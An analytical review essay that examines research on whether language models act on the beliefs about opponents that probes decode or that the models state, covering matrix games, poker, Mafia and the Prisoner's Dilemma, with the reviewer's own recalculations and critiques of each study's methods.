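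*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the features a truth probe relies on also influence the model's answers. The study instructed Google's Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly and used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into many separate features, most of them inactive at any one time. It ranked 16,384 features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" depended on each. The top 100 in each ranking had 12 features in common, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance. Still, most of the features the probe relied on were not among those with the greatest influence on the answer.

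The researchers then removed features and counted how many answers flipped. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Part of this difference arises because they had selected the shared features for their influence on the answer. The difference was also smaller when they ranked the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, with shared features flipping 12.2% of answers and probe-only features 8.5%. The low overlap between the lists is more important because it suggests that a probe's direction can combine a small part that drives the model's behaviour with a larger part that mostly doesn't, which would dilute the effect of adding the whole direction.

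When steering fails, the model may still be using the information. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), researchers decoded a signal related to a model's errors on medical questions but could not correct those errors by steering along it. Erasing the signal, however, lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, so the model had been using something in that direction. The researchers argue that the signal was entangled with the rest of the calculation, so any steering also disturbed information the model needed. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) reports a similar limit in an artificial reasoning task. At a site where the researchers had already verified a causal role, the effect of linear steering grew steadily with its strength but never became large enough.

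### The reply, and what it leaves open

Sobotka and colleagues accept that the model's action may depend on a richer representation that only partly overlaps with the probe's direction. They argue that this would still be a belief-action gap, because the accurate estimate is present when the model chooses, in a form that any later component could read in its first step. If the representation behind the action doesn't fully use that estimate, the model is failing to turn available information into good moves, and poor routing of the information would be one possible cause.

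This answer is reasonable if the question is only whether the model could play better, but it is less convincing as a defence of the steering evidence. Suppose a model kept two equally accurate copies of its estimate and always played the best response to the second. Steering the first copy would not affect its play, even though there would be no gap. A weak steering effect is therefore evidence of a gap only if we already know that the model plays worse than its information allows. The researchers have separate evidence for that from payoffs, which they call central and which involves no steering. But then the payoffs establish the gap, and the steering experiment can at most help explain it.

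The remaining work is also harder than the reply makes it sound. Sobotka and colleagues describe it as a single comparison of expected payoffs, but the model has to multiply its belief by payoff differences that are new in every game. As with the opponent's type, no fixed set of linear weights can do that. The model has to do the multiplication within its remaining layers, without writing anything down, so a belief can be easy to decode and still be hard for the model to use.

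### Is an unused estimate a belief?

The disagreement is partly about what should count as a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards that a representation can meet to varying degrees. The table lists them alongside the evidence from the games.

| Standard | What it asks for | Evidence from the games |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right where the model should have true beliefs | Good for four of the five targets |
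| Coherence | It obeys the rules of probability, and rewording a statement doesn't change it | Probes stay about as accurate after changes to labels and prompt order, but the softmax makes the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the model does |
| Uniformity | One method of decoding works across different subjects | Each target has its own probe, often at a different layer |
| Use | The model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to output | Steering has a consistent but limited effect, and is close to chance for gpt-oss 20B in poker |

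Sobotka and colleagues rely mainly on accuracy. They argue that the other standards compensate for the lack of a known right answer in most work on beliefs, and that games don't have this problem because the researchers set the hidden facts. This is a fair point about coherence and uniformity, which partly serve as checks when the truth is unknown.

Herrmann and Levinstein give an example of how accuracy can mislead. Earlier researchers had trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones, with accuracy above 80% on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negations. The probes had relied on a feature that coincided with truth only in the original sentences. The hidden facts in the games are unambiguous, but a probe could still rely on a pattern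 that holds only for opponents drawn in one way.

A model can represent the right answer and still not meet the standard of use. Herrmann and Levinstein include this standard because beliefs are supposed to guide action, and an accurate representation may not. They check for use by intervening on the representation, as the steering experiment does. If researchers reverse a model's representation of truth and the model then misjudges statements it had judged correctly, that is evidence that it was using the representation.

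They also warn that use is hard to test because a model's output depends on its goals as well as its beliefs. An honest speaker and a liar both benefit from knowing the truth but say different things. Matrix games avoid much of this difficulty, since the prompt states the goal and the payoffs, and the best action follows from the belief. They are therefore unusually well suited to testing for use, and it is a pity that the definition of an internal belief does not require it.

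Sobotka and colleagues say that their definition of belief doesn't presuppose that the model uses the estimate, and that their analysis is meant to measure whether it does. If the definition required the model to use the estimate, a complete belief-action gap would be impossible, because an estimate with no influence on the action wouldn't count as a belief.

Their definition causes a problem when a model acts on a mistaken estimate. Suppose the opponent has played A in 70% of rounds, but the model chooses its move using a cruder estimate, based on the last few rounds, that puts the probability of A at 0.5. In the first payoff table, the model would then play B, the best response to 0.5. If the hidden state also contains the full count, a probe trained on the true strategies will use that count and output 0.7. This would be classed as a failure to act on a correct belief, even though the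 model responded correctly to a worse estimate that the probe was never trained to decode.

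## How often does play fit the belief, and what does the mismatch cost?

A model that doesn't act on its best estimate loses points, and researchers can measure that loss without changing the hidden state. In 1,000 two-action matrix games, Sobotka and colleagues compared the average points each model earned against the opponent's true strategy with the average it would have earned by always playing the best response to the decoded belief.

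In the first payoff table, against an opponent who plays A 70% of the time, A earns 5.5 on average and B earns 4.6. Suppose the probe decodes a belief of 0.68 that the opponent will play A, and the model plays A with probability 0.6. The best response to the decoded belief is to play A every time, which earns 5.5. The model's mixture earns 0.6 × 5.5 + 0.4 × 4.6, or 5.14, and choosing at random earns 5.05. The model therefore gains 0.09 of the 0.45 points between random and optimal play, or 20%. With two actions, this share is always 2*q* − 1, where *q* is the probability that the model plays the better action.

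In all three open-weight models, best-responding to the decoded belief would have earned significantly more than the model's own play, with gains in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B's own play closed only 34.4% of the distance from random to optimal. Best-responding to its decoded belief would have closed 96.2% of the remaining distance, for a total of about 97.5%. The same pattern appeared with verbal beliefs, and the conclusion held when each model's mixture over actions was replaced with its single most probable action.

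By the formula above, 34.4% means that Llama gave the better action an average probability of about 0.67, with each game weighted by what was at stake. This is poor play, since choosing at random would give 0.5.

### What the 95% counts

The 95% includes any gain, however small. A language model gives at least a little probability to every next token, so it nearly always plays the worse action with some probability. In the example, a model that played A with probability 0.99 would earn 5.491 points. Best-responding to the decoded belief would add only 0.009 points, but the game would still count as a gain.

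This means that a gain appears almost whenever the decoded belief points to the better action, even if the model plays very well. The 95% therefore mainly measures how often the decoded belief implies the right move, and the 34.4% is much better evidence of how badly Llama plays.

You can also find the right move in most of these games without knowing anything about the opponent, by treating the opponent's two actions as equally likely and picking the action with the higher average payoff. In the example, this rule wrongly picks B, which averages 5 to A's 4.5. But when payoffs and opponents are both drawn uniformly, as in the study, it picks the better action in 86% of games, so 86% is the baseline for judging the 95%.

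### How many of the points depend on the opponent?

The same comparison works for payoffs. Let *x* be how much more A pays than B when the opponent plays A, and *y* how much more it pays when the opponent plays B. If the opponent plays A with probability *p*, the two actions differ by *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* in expected payoff, and optimal play beats random play by half the size of that difference. Averaging over the games gives

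$$\text{optimal} - \text{random} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\lvert px+(1-p)y\rvert \approx 1.35, \qquad \text{simple rule} - \text{random} = \tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}\,\lvert x+y\rvert = \tfrac76 \approx 1.17.$$

The simple rule, which ignores the history, closes about 87% of the distance. In the table below, the percentages for Llama and its decoded belief come from the study's results. The other percentages and all the payoffs are calculated from how the researchers drew the games.

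| Way of playing | Average payoff | Share of the distance from random to optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 5.00 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B's own play | 5.46 | 34.4% |
| Play a dominant action if there is one, otherwise choose at random | 5.83 | 62% |
| Pick the action with the higher average payoff | 6.17 | 87% |
| Best response to Llama's decoded belief | 6.31 | 97.5% |
| Best response to the true strategy | 6.35 | 100% |

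Llama earned about 0.89 points a round less than optimal play would have. It could have recovered about 0.70 of those points by comparing average payoffs, without looking at the opponent's moves. Acting on the decoded belief would have recovered only about 0.15 more. Most of the loss therefore did not come from failing to use its information about the opponent.

This also explains why best-responding to the models' verbal beliefs beat their own play, even though those beliefs were sometimes barely more accurate than a constant guess of 0.5. The simple rule in the table is to best-respond to that constant guess, and it does much better than Llama.

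About half of the games have a dominant action, but they account for 62% of the distance between random and optimal play, because the two actions tend to differ more in those games. To end up at 34.4% while always playing the dominant action, Llama would have had to do far worse than random in the remaining games, giving the better action a probability of about 0.14. It is much more likely that Llama often misses dominant actions, probably in part because the models prefer particular letters.

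When a model fails to play a dominant action, the mistake still fits the definition of a belief-action gap, since that action is the best choice under every possible belief. But the mistake isn't a failure to use a belief about the opponent, and decoding or stating that belief more accurately wouldn't fix it.

Sobotka and colleagues don't report results separately for games with and without a dominant action. If the models lost about as much in both, the main problem would be in comparing payoffs or choosing a letter. If they lost mostly in games without a dominant action, that would be better evidence that they had inferred something about the opponent but didn't use it.

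The most informative games are those in which the decoded belief and the simple rule imply different actions. There should be well over 100 of these among the 1,000. In these games, a model that uses its belief should usually act on it, while one that only compares payoffs should follow the simple rule. The researchers already have the payoffs, beliefs and moves, so they could run this check without any new games.

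None of this changes the finding that the models play much worse than they could. But the payoff test doesn't measure the calculation behind the move, so it can't show which part fails.

### Better play with a less accurate belief

The researchers also measured how often models chose the best response in the games with two described opponents, where the number of reasoning hops varied. They ran 600 games and included the payoffs in all three versions of the prompt so that each game had a best response. Both the best-response rate and the accuracy of the beliefs fell from one hop to two. At three hops, the best-response rate rose to 0.94 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.86 for Qwen3 32B, above their one-hop rates, even though the opponent's type was hardest to decode at three hops.

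Sobotka and colleagues suggest two explanations, which they present as hypotheses:

- At three hops, the models may choose their moves directly from the history and the payoffs without first working out which type they face.
- The one-hop and two-hop prompts list possible strategies for the opponent, and these may mislead the models. The two-hop prompt lists the most, with four, and has the lowest rate. The three-hop prompt lists none.

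A third possibility is unrelated to how the models reason. At three hops, each type plays the equilibrium strategy of a zero-sum game. When that strategy is mixed, it makes the other player indifferent between its actions. In the sample prompt, the first type plays A with probability 0.51, and the model earns 6.37 on average from either action. Against the second type, it earns 6.14 on average from either. Both actions are best responses to both types, so neither choice can be a mistake.

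The paper doesn't say how the researchers scored such ties. If small rounding differences or the scoring code broke them in favour of A, a model biased towards the letter A would get a high score without inferring anything. If the researchers counted both actions as correct, the model would get a perfect score in these games.

If the games also included some with a fixed equilibrium action, the opponent would make the same move in every round, making a good reply relatively easy to find. So the rise at three hops may come mostly from the games themselves. The rise is weak evidence that a model can play well without knowing its opponent's type, or that listing strategies in the prompt does harm. Reporting points lost instead of the share of best responses would remove the problem, because choosing between tied actions loses no points.

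### A stronger model and a larger game

Sobotka and colleagues repeated the payoff test with GPT-5.4 mini in 300 games, using the beliefs it stated. In two-action games, best-responding to those beliefs raised its expected payoff in only 8.5% of trials, and the average payoff was about the same as from its actual play. In three-action games, best-responding raised the expected payoff in 28.1% of trials. The researchers conclude that frontier models are closing the gap in the simplest games but that it reopens in slightly larger ones.

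The 8.5% isn't directly comparable with the 95% for the open-weight models. The count includes tiny gains, so it could be this low only if GPT-5.4 mini put practically all its probability on one action in most games, or if the researchers recorded only the action it chose. In either case, most of its games lacked the small probability on the worse action that is enough to count as a gain. The average payoffs are a safer basis for comparison, and they also favour GPT-5.4 mini.

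The mismatch rate rises from 8.5% in two-action games to 28.1% in three-action games partly because dominant actions are rarer, occurring in about half of the two-action games but only one in nine of the three-action games. If GPT-5.4 mini never missed a dominant action, all its mismatches in two-action games came from the half without one, where its mismatch rate would be about 17%. The same rate in three-action games without a dominant action would give an overall three-action rate of about 15%. On this assumption, the scarcity of dominant actions accounts for about a third of the rise.

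The rest could come from the extra arithmetic. With two actions, the model has to compare two averages of two payoffs each. With three, it has to compare three averages of three payoffs each, and two of the actions are wrong instead of one. The belief also has more parts. These results fit a model that uses its beliefs but makes more errors in longer calculations.

### Can models act on a belief that someone gives them?

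In *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) tested whether models act on a belief about their opponent by giving them that belief. They told models how many steps ahead an opponent reasons, which determines what that opponent will do, and checked whether the model chose the best response. They define regret as the payoff a model loses by not choosing the best response. In two of their three games, they counted a choice as correct only if its regret was zero.

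One of these was the money request game. Two players each ask for a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should therefore ask for 19 and earn 39. The best reply to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11. Nobody can undercut 11, so the best reply to it is 20, and the cycle starts again.

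To rule out memorised answers, the researchers also made a new matrix game with six actions for each player and no story. The first player chooses from A to F, the second chooses from K to P, and both receive the same payoff. If the second player chooses K, the first player's best reply is B. The best reply to B is O, to O is E, to E is M, and to M is A. The best reply to A is M again, so the chain stops there. A model that makes a mistake at any step will usually choose the wrong action.

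The third game was the beauty contest, in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two-thirds and a naive player picks 50, the next steps of reasoning lead to 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8. Answers within 5% of the right number counted as correct.

Most of the eight model configurations, which included OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 32B, could best-respond to opponents who reasoned several steps ahead. Models trained to reason did clearly better than the others. Many errors in the beauty contest were arithmetic mistakes, and accepting answers within 10% often removed them.

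So language models can act correctly on a belief in at least some conditions, but these were much easier than the matrix games of Sobotka and colleagues. In the money request game and the new matrix game, the supplied belief led to a single action by the opponent, so the last step was to find the move with the largest payoff against that action. A belief that the opponent plays A 70% of the time requires averaging the weighted payoffs for each possible move. The models could also reason before answering, while the open-weight models in Sobotka and colleagues' study had to reply with a single letter.

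The researchers then stopped supplying the belief. In the beauty contest, the models' choices changed with the description of the opponent. For example, o3 usually reasoned two steps ahead against a human but went straight to the equilibrium against an expert. These results are harder to use as a test of whether actions fit beliefs, because the researchers estimated the models' beliefs partly from their choices, and a belief inferred from a choice will tend to agree with it.

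In the money request game, several models gave up on step-by-step reasoning and chose amounts that the mixed equilibrium includes. They kept picking one or a few of these amounts instead of randomising as the equilibrium requires, even when the researchers raised the sampling temperature from 0.25 to 0.75. Against an opponent who plays the equilibrium, this doesn't lower a model's expected payoff, because all the amounts in the mixture earn the same. The model does worse only if an opponent notices the habit and undercuts it.

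### Do models act on the beliefs they state?

In longer games, researchers can ask a model for its beliefs as it plays and compare them with its next move. *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this in Texas Hold'em, with language models playing against one another and against programs with fixed strategies. Each model kept a written profile of every opponent, with numerical ratings for traits such as aggressiveness and risk tolerance, and saw these profiles whenever it had to act.

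To test whether the profiles mattered, Wang and colleagues changed the number for one trait and left everything else in the prompt alone. They ran each condition 50 times for every model and direction of change:

| Trait changed | Decisions that changed | Consistency with the expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressiveness | 26% | 89% |
| Risk tolerance | 27% | 88% |

Some decisions would have changed on a second run anyway. If these chance changes are equally likely to go in either direction, then about as many decisions changed by chance in the right direction as the 11% or 12% that changed in the wrong one. That leaves about 20% of all decisions that changed because of the new number, which is good evidence that models use beliefs about opponents when the prompt states them.

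The model may have used the profile in the other decisions too, since a player with a very weak hand may do best to fold whether the opponent is cautious or aggressive. To find out how often the model should have changed its move, the researchers would need the expected payoff of each action against each version of the opponent.

Wang and colleagues also had each model explain its action before taking it. They called an explanation faithful if it agreed with the action and with facts about the hand, such as the estimated chance of winning, and rationalized if it contained a contradiction, gave an implausible reason, or left out a belief that mattered. Most explanations were faithful before the shared cards appeared. Many more were rationalized afterwards, at a similar rate in all three later stages.

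The rise could partly reflect the later stages being harder to judge. Language models did some of the judging, and their faithfulness scores had rank correlations of only 0.29 to 0.39 with scores based on a fixed set of poker rules. Agreement was weaker once the shared cards had appeared. Moderate correlations are reasonable because the rules covered only the actions, while the judges also read the explanations, but they leave considerable doubt about how many explanations were rationalized.

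### Votes and suspicions

Stated beliefs and actions agree much more often in Mafia, a game in which a few players secretly belong to the Mafia and everyone votes on whom to eliminate. *MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) questioned every surviving player after each public message. The questions went to a copy of the player's conversation, so the questions and answers couldn't affect later play.

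In 30 Mafia games between DeepSeek models, players outside the Mafia voted for the person they had just ranked as most suspicious in 176 of 204 votes, or 86.3%. Random voting would have matched 23.5% of the time. A vote requires almost no calculation once the player has a suspect, which probably explains much of the difference from the matrix games. The discussion could have influenced the ranking and the vote separately, so the match doesn't prove that the stated suspicion caused the vote.

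Votes that matched a player's stated beliefs could still be poor, because those beliefs were often wrong. When players in these games said they were at least 80% confident about someone's role, their confidence averaged 89.6%, but they were right 61.4% of the time.

Some of the 28 votes that didn't match the reported suspicion may reflect noise in the models' answers. When Karpov and colleagues asked the same questions five times at each of nine saved points, 42 of 90 pairs of answers disagreed. Most of the disagreement came during introductions and night actions rather than before votes.

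Whether a vote fits a player's belief can also depend on which question researchers use to measure the belief. In one game, Bailey ranked Gray as the most suspicious player but, in a separate answer, labelled Gray an innocent villager with a confidence of 75. Bailey then voted for Gray, which fit the ranking but contradicted the label. Gray's vote was a clearer mismatch. Gray had correctly labelled Logan as Mafia and Bailey as a villager, but voted for Bailey.

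Play fit belief least in the chess variant that Joshi studied. Most of the captures he examined were on squares the model hadn't named as possible locations of the Regent, about as many as expected by chance. These captures aren't necessarily mistakes, because taking a valuable piece can be a good move even if it isn't the Regent. The model also listed only its leading candidates, and it may have given some probability to squares it left out.

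Karpov and colleagues replayed games from saved points to see what happens after a bad vote. They replayed each decision 20 times, once with the player's original message and 19 times with alternatives, many of which changed the vote. In three cases, the player had correctly identified a Mafia member but voted for an innocent player, and the villagers won 3 of the 60 replays. They won 6 of 100 replays from five bad votes where the player had not identified any Mafia members, and 17 of 60 from three decisions chosen at random.

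These replays don't isolate the effect of voting against one's own belief, because the alternatives changed the wording as well as the vote and each was played out only once. The villagers also lost most of the replays with alternative messages, so many of these positions may have been nearly lost already, leaving little to gain from a vote that matched the player's belief.

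## Does stating the belief or reasoning aloud bring action into line?

If a model encodes a good estimate of its opponent but doesn't act on it, putting the estimate into text might help. Researchers can write it into the prompt, or the model can write out its reasoning before it moves. An estimate in the text passes through all of the model's layers, whereas one that first appears in a middle layer can affect the move only through the remaining layers.

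### Writing the decoded belief into the prompt

Sobotka and colleagues wrote each decoded belief into the prompt and compared the model's play with and without it. They ran 2,000 trials each of the matrix games and poker, and 300 of The Chameleon. They measured how much the action probabilities (by total variation distance) and the expected payoff changed.

Play changed a lot, but neither version consistently earned more. The added belief also weakened the models' preference for the letter A, because it raised the probability of the best response in games where that response was labeled B. The researchers conclude that models respond more strongly to a belief in the prompt than to one in the hidden state, but don't reliably play better with either.

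The size of the change is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because any extra sentence in a prompt can change the answer, and the experiment has no control in which the prompt states a belief from a different game. The Texas Hold'em experiment by Wang and colleagues isolates the effect better because it changed only one number in an opponent's profile. About a quarter of the decisions changed, mostly in the expected direction.

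### How play can change without improving

With two actions, the change in play and the change in payoff are closely related. Suppose the added text moves the probability of A from *q* to *q*′, and A earns *D* points more than B on average against the actual opponent. Then

$$\text{total variation distance} = |q'-q|, \qquad \text{change in payoff} = (q'-q)\,D.$$

The distance is the same whichever way the probability moves, but the payoff rises only if the probability moves towards the better action. In the first payoff table, *D* is 0.9 against an opponent who plays A 70% of the time, so raising the model's probability of playing A from 0.3 to 0.8 gains 0.45 points. If B were better by the same margin, the same change would lose 0.45 points.

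Weakening the letter bias could change the model's actions a lot with no average gain. Suppose a model plays A with probability 0.9 in every game, and this falls to 0.5 when a belief is included in the prompt. The total variation distance between the two action distributions is 0.4. But with random payoffs, A is the better action in half of the games, so the model's gains in that half and losses in the other cancel out on average. Copying the opponent's letter would have a similar result. If the prompt includes a belief that the opponent will probably play A, the model may just become more likely to answer A, which is the better action only half the time.

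By the calculation in the payoff section, Llama 3.1 70B earned about 5.46 points a round in the matrix games and would have earned about 6.31 by best-responding to its decoded belief. If it had used the stated belief to choose its best response, the improvement would have been obvious in 2,000 games. Lack of access to the estimate is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. The model still had to weigh two sets of payoffs by the stated probabilities and answer with a single letter, without writing down any working.

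The poker result is harder to interpret, because a belief about the opponent's card doesn't determine the best bet. Suppose you hold the 4 and are sure your opponent holds the 6. A bet of 20 chips wins the pot if the opponent folds and loses 20 more chips if the opponent calls. Whether to bet therefore also depends on how likely this opponent is to fold, and the decoded belief is only about the card.

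### A model that reasons before it moves

The Prisoner's Dilemma study by Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. The model played 250 thirty-round games, 50 against each of five opponents. One opponent always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random, and one played tit-for-tat. The fifth, grim trigger, cooperated until the model defected, then defected for the rest of the game.

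Each player earned 3 points when both cooperated and 1 when both defected. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 5, and the cooperator earned nothing. The prompt showed the last ten rounds and gave a 70% chance that the game would continue after the current round. Against tit-for-tat, always cooperating earns an expected 3/0.3, or 10 points, while always defecting earns 5 + 0.7/0.3, or about 7.3. Cooperating is therefore the best reply to tit-for-tat, while defecting is the best reply to the constant and random opponents.

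To track the model's belief as it reasoned, the researchers split its reasoning into sentences. After each sentence, they cut the reasoning short and asked the model two multiple-choice questions: which of the five kinds of opponent it faced, and whether it would cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability the model gave to each answer letter.

The questions that Tirapongprasert and colleagues call "probes" measure the model's verbal beliefs many times within a single move. They involve no trained classifier, so there is no risk that a probe has learned the answers from its labels. But each question lists the five possible opponents, which the game prompt doesn't, so it may lead the model to identify an opponent it hadn't identified while playing.

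| Opponent | Correctly identified before reasoning | Correctly identified after reasoning | Probability of best action before | Probability of best action after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 0.71 | 0.35 |

The clearest sign that reasoning helps a model act on its belief comes from games against an opponent that always defects. Before writing anything, the model identified this opponent 91% of the time, but its probability of defecting was only 0.34. By the end of its reasoning, it identified the opponent only slightly more often, but its probability of defecting had risen to 0.94.

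Some of that rise was unrelated to the opponent. Before reasoning, the model's probability of defecting was between 0.27 and 0.34 against each of four opponents, excluding grim trigger, for which the best action changes during the game. After reasoning, it was 0.65 against tit-for-tat and between 0.83 and 0.94 against the other three. Reasoning therefore made the model's moves depend more on the opponent, but it also made the model defect more against all four. This improved its play where defection was best and worsened it against tit-for-tat.

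It also explains the good play against the random opponent, which the model rarely identified. The high score against grim trigger is more misleading. After a single defection, grim trigger defects for the rest of the game, so defecting becomes the best reply. A model that makes the mistake of defecting early can therefore score well in nearly every later round. The model's probability of defecting against grim trigger rose from 0.63 in the first ten rounds to 0.93 in the last ten.

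### Losing the right answer

In 94.6% of the rounds against tit-for-tat that ended with the wrong identification, the model had identified its opponent correctly earlier in its reasoning. In round 10 of one game, for example, the probability of tit-for-tat rose to nearly 1 around sentence 50 of the reasoning and stayed there until sentence 67, when the model returned to its own defection in round 3. By sentence 75 that probability was near 0, and the probability of defecting was rising.

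The 94.6% figure needs a comparison before it can be taken as evidence that the model repeatedly talked itself out of a correct conclusion. Before any reasoning, the model chose tit-for-tat in about half of all rounds against that opponent, so many of the earlier right answers may have been first guesses. A belief that fluctuates during long reasoning also has many chances to be right at least once. If each of 50 readings had an independent 5% chance of favouring tit-for-tat, at least one would do so 92% of the time. Real readings aren't independent, but counting how often the model briefly favoured tit-for-tat against other opponents would show how unusual 94.6% is.

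Some of the final answers were also reasonable. The model saw only ten rounds of history, and after ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat looks exactly like an opponent who always defects. Tirapongprasert and colleagues acknowledge that a low probability for the true opponent isn't always an error of inference. A good player could still tell the two apart by cooperating once, which gives up 1 point in that round, and seeing whether the opponent copies the move in the next. The model needed to experiment as well as reason better about the history it had.

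The researchers describe the failure as premature commitment to a wrong belief. That description doesn't fit tit-for-tat very well within a single round, because the model's beliefs about this opponent settled later than its beliefs about any other. It fits better across rounds, where sentences expressing confusion became rarer as the games went on, whether or not the model was right. From the first ten rounds to the last ten, the average probability the model gave to tit-for-tat fell from 0.56 to 0.43, while its probability of defecting against this opponent rose from 0.55 to 0.73.

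By that stage, the model's moves matched its beliefs better than they served its interests. A player who believes that the opponent always defects should defect, and the model mostly did. The more closely a player's actions follow its beliefs, the more a wrong belief harms its results.

### Does the belief drive the decision?

The belief usually reached its final value before the action did. Tirapongprasert and colleagues found the following median settling points, as a share of the reasoning text:

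- 29% for the opponent that always defected
- 40% for the one that always cooperated
- 67% for the random opponent
- 82% for grim trigger
- 88% for tit-for-tat

The action settled at a median of 98%.

They also tested whether changes in the belief predict later changes in the action. If *b*ₖ is the probability of the true opponent after sentence *k*, *a*ₖ is the probability of defecting, and Δ is the change from the previous sentence, a regression of this kind has the form

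$$\Delta a_k = \sum_{l}\left(\beta_{ba}^{(l)}\,\Delta b_{k-l} + \beta_{aa}^{(l)}\,\Delta a_{k-l}\right) + \varepsilon_k .$$

The coefficient β_ba measures how well an earlier change in belief predicts a change in action, controlling for earlier changes in action. A second regression swaps belief and action to give β_ab. β_ba was larger than β_ab at every lag and for every opponent. The standardized difference ranged from 0.032 for grim trigger to 0.168 for the opponent that always cooperated.

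This shows that changes in belief come before changes in action, but not that they cause them. Suppose the model always reviewed the history, then compared payoffs, then decided to defect regardless of what it had found. Reviewing a history full of cooperation would raise the probability of "always cooperates", and the probability of defecting would rise a few sentences later. Changes in belief would predict changes in action, even though altering the belief would not change the move.

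The prompt encourages this order because it mentions what the opponent is likely to do before what action best serves the model's own long-run interest, and tells the model to think about both. The belief could also appear to lead only because the readings of the action were noisier than those of the belief, since a noisy measurement is a poor predictor.

In a second experiment, the researchers intervened by removing one sentence at a time from the reasoning and measuring how much the model's predictions of later sentences changed. They treated two sentences as linked if the change was at least eight times the average for sentences that far apart. In a round against the always-cooperating opponent, removing the sentence that first noted the opponent's consistent cooperation affected later sentences where the belief settled.

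This is good evidence that the written reasoning influences what follows. But the later sentences stayed as the model had written them, including any that restated the missing conclusion. The experiment also measured predictions of text rather than the final move. A more direct test would replace the sentence identifying the opponent with a false one, let the model continue, and see whether its move changed. Tirapongprasert and colleagues say that internal representations guide the decision, but they don't claim that these are its only cause.

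### Concepts the model doesn't write down

Written reasoning may also leave out information that affects the move. Tirapongprasert and colleagues looked for such information with the Jacobian lens, a method Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026. The lens turns a hidden state from an intermediate layer into a ranked list of words that the state makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later.

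The translation is necessary because different layers can store the same information along different directions. For each layer ℓ, the method estimates how a small change in the hidden state at token *t* affects the final layer at that token and the ones after it, then averages over many positions and prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right].$$

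Multiplying a hidden state by this matrix converts it approximately into the form used by the final layer. The model's output step then turns the result into a score for every word or piece of a word. Sobotka and colleagues decoded the secret word in The Chameleon by comparing hidden states with word embeddings, without this conversion. Their method performed poorly, and the lens would be a natural replacement for it.

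In the seventeenth round of one game against tit-for-tat, the lens ranked "exploit" and related words highly about 3% of the way through the reasoning, 605 tokens before the text used the word. It also picked up a Chinese word for retaliation. Across all 250 games, the researchers grouped frequent words into seven families and counted how often a family appeared among the top 20 candidates during a round but never in the written reasoning:

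| Words in the family | Share of rounds where the lens found them but the text omitted them |
|---|---|
| selfish, vulnerable, sucker, naive | 96.9% |
| exploit and related words | 73.9% |
| punish, retaliate, vengeance and related words | 70.6% |
| forever, permanent, permanently | 68.3% |
| unlikely, inconsistent, confused, stuck and related words | 47.4% |
| risk, betray, gamble and related words | 46.8% |
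| mirror, reciprocate, mutual, forgive and related words | 2.4% |

These percentages partly reflect ordinary word choice, since a model can discuss the danger of earning nothing without writing "sucker". The threshold for detection is also low, because the lens lists twenty candidates at every token of a long text and a word family has to appear only once. Running the same count on unrelated word families would show how many appear by chance.

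The differences between opponents are more informative. The researchers divided each round's reasoning into 40 parts, and words about punishment appeared in 68% to 74% of them against tit-for-tat, grim trigger and the random opponent, compared with 56% to 59% against opponents that always made the same move. The higher figures make sense because tit-for-tat and grim trigger punish defection, and a random opponent can easily seem to. But the reasoning also differed between opponents, and the lens reads hidden states that depend on that text.

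Nobody has tested whether these concepts affect the move. Tirapongprasert and colleagues suggest removing them from the hidden state at the point where the belief settles. If the model's decisions then changed, that would show a serious limitation in any method that uses written reasoning to find out why a model acted.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

One study found a weak link between beliefs and actions, and the other a close one. They differ in almost every part of their design:

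| | Sobotka and colleagues | Tirapongprasert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | Three general models with 20 to 70 billion parameters | One reasoning model with 14 billion |
| Answer format | A single letter in the matrix games | Long reasoning, then a move |
| Payoffs | New in every matrix game | The same Prisoner's Dilemma throughout |
| Opponents | Fixed strategies in the matrix games, other models elsewhere | Two of the five react to the model's moves |
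| Belief | Decoded by a trained probe, or stated in answer to one question | Stated in answer to a question after each sentence |
| Evidence about the link | Steering, added text and payoffs | Timing, and a comparison of rounds with strong and weak beliefs |

The answer format probably matters most. In the matrix games, the model had to infer the opponent's strategy and calculate the best response before answering with a single letter. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could write down its conclusion about the opponent, read it back, and write out the payoff comparison. The results before and after reasoning support this explanation. With the same prompts, the same model identified the always-defecting opponent almost as well before reasoning as after, but rarely acted on it until it had reasoned.

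Differences in how the two studies measured beliefs would also make the link between belief and action look stronger in the second. Once the model has written that its opponent always cooperates, it can draw on that sentence for both multiple-choice answers. A probe on the hidden state in a matrix game decodes an estimate that the model may never have put into words. Sobotka and colleagues also compared play with the best possible payoff, which is a stricter test than checking whether stronger beliefs tend to accompany better moves.

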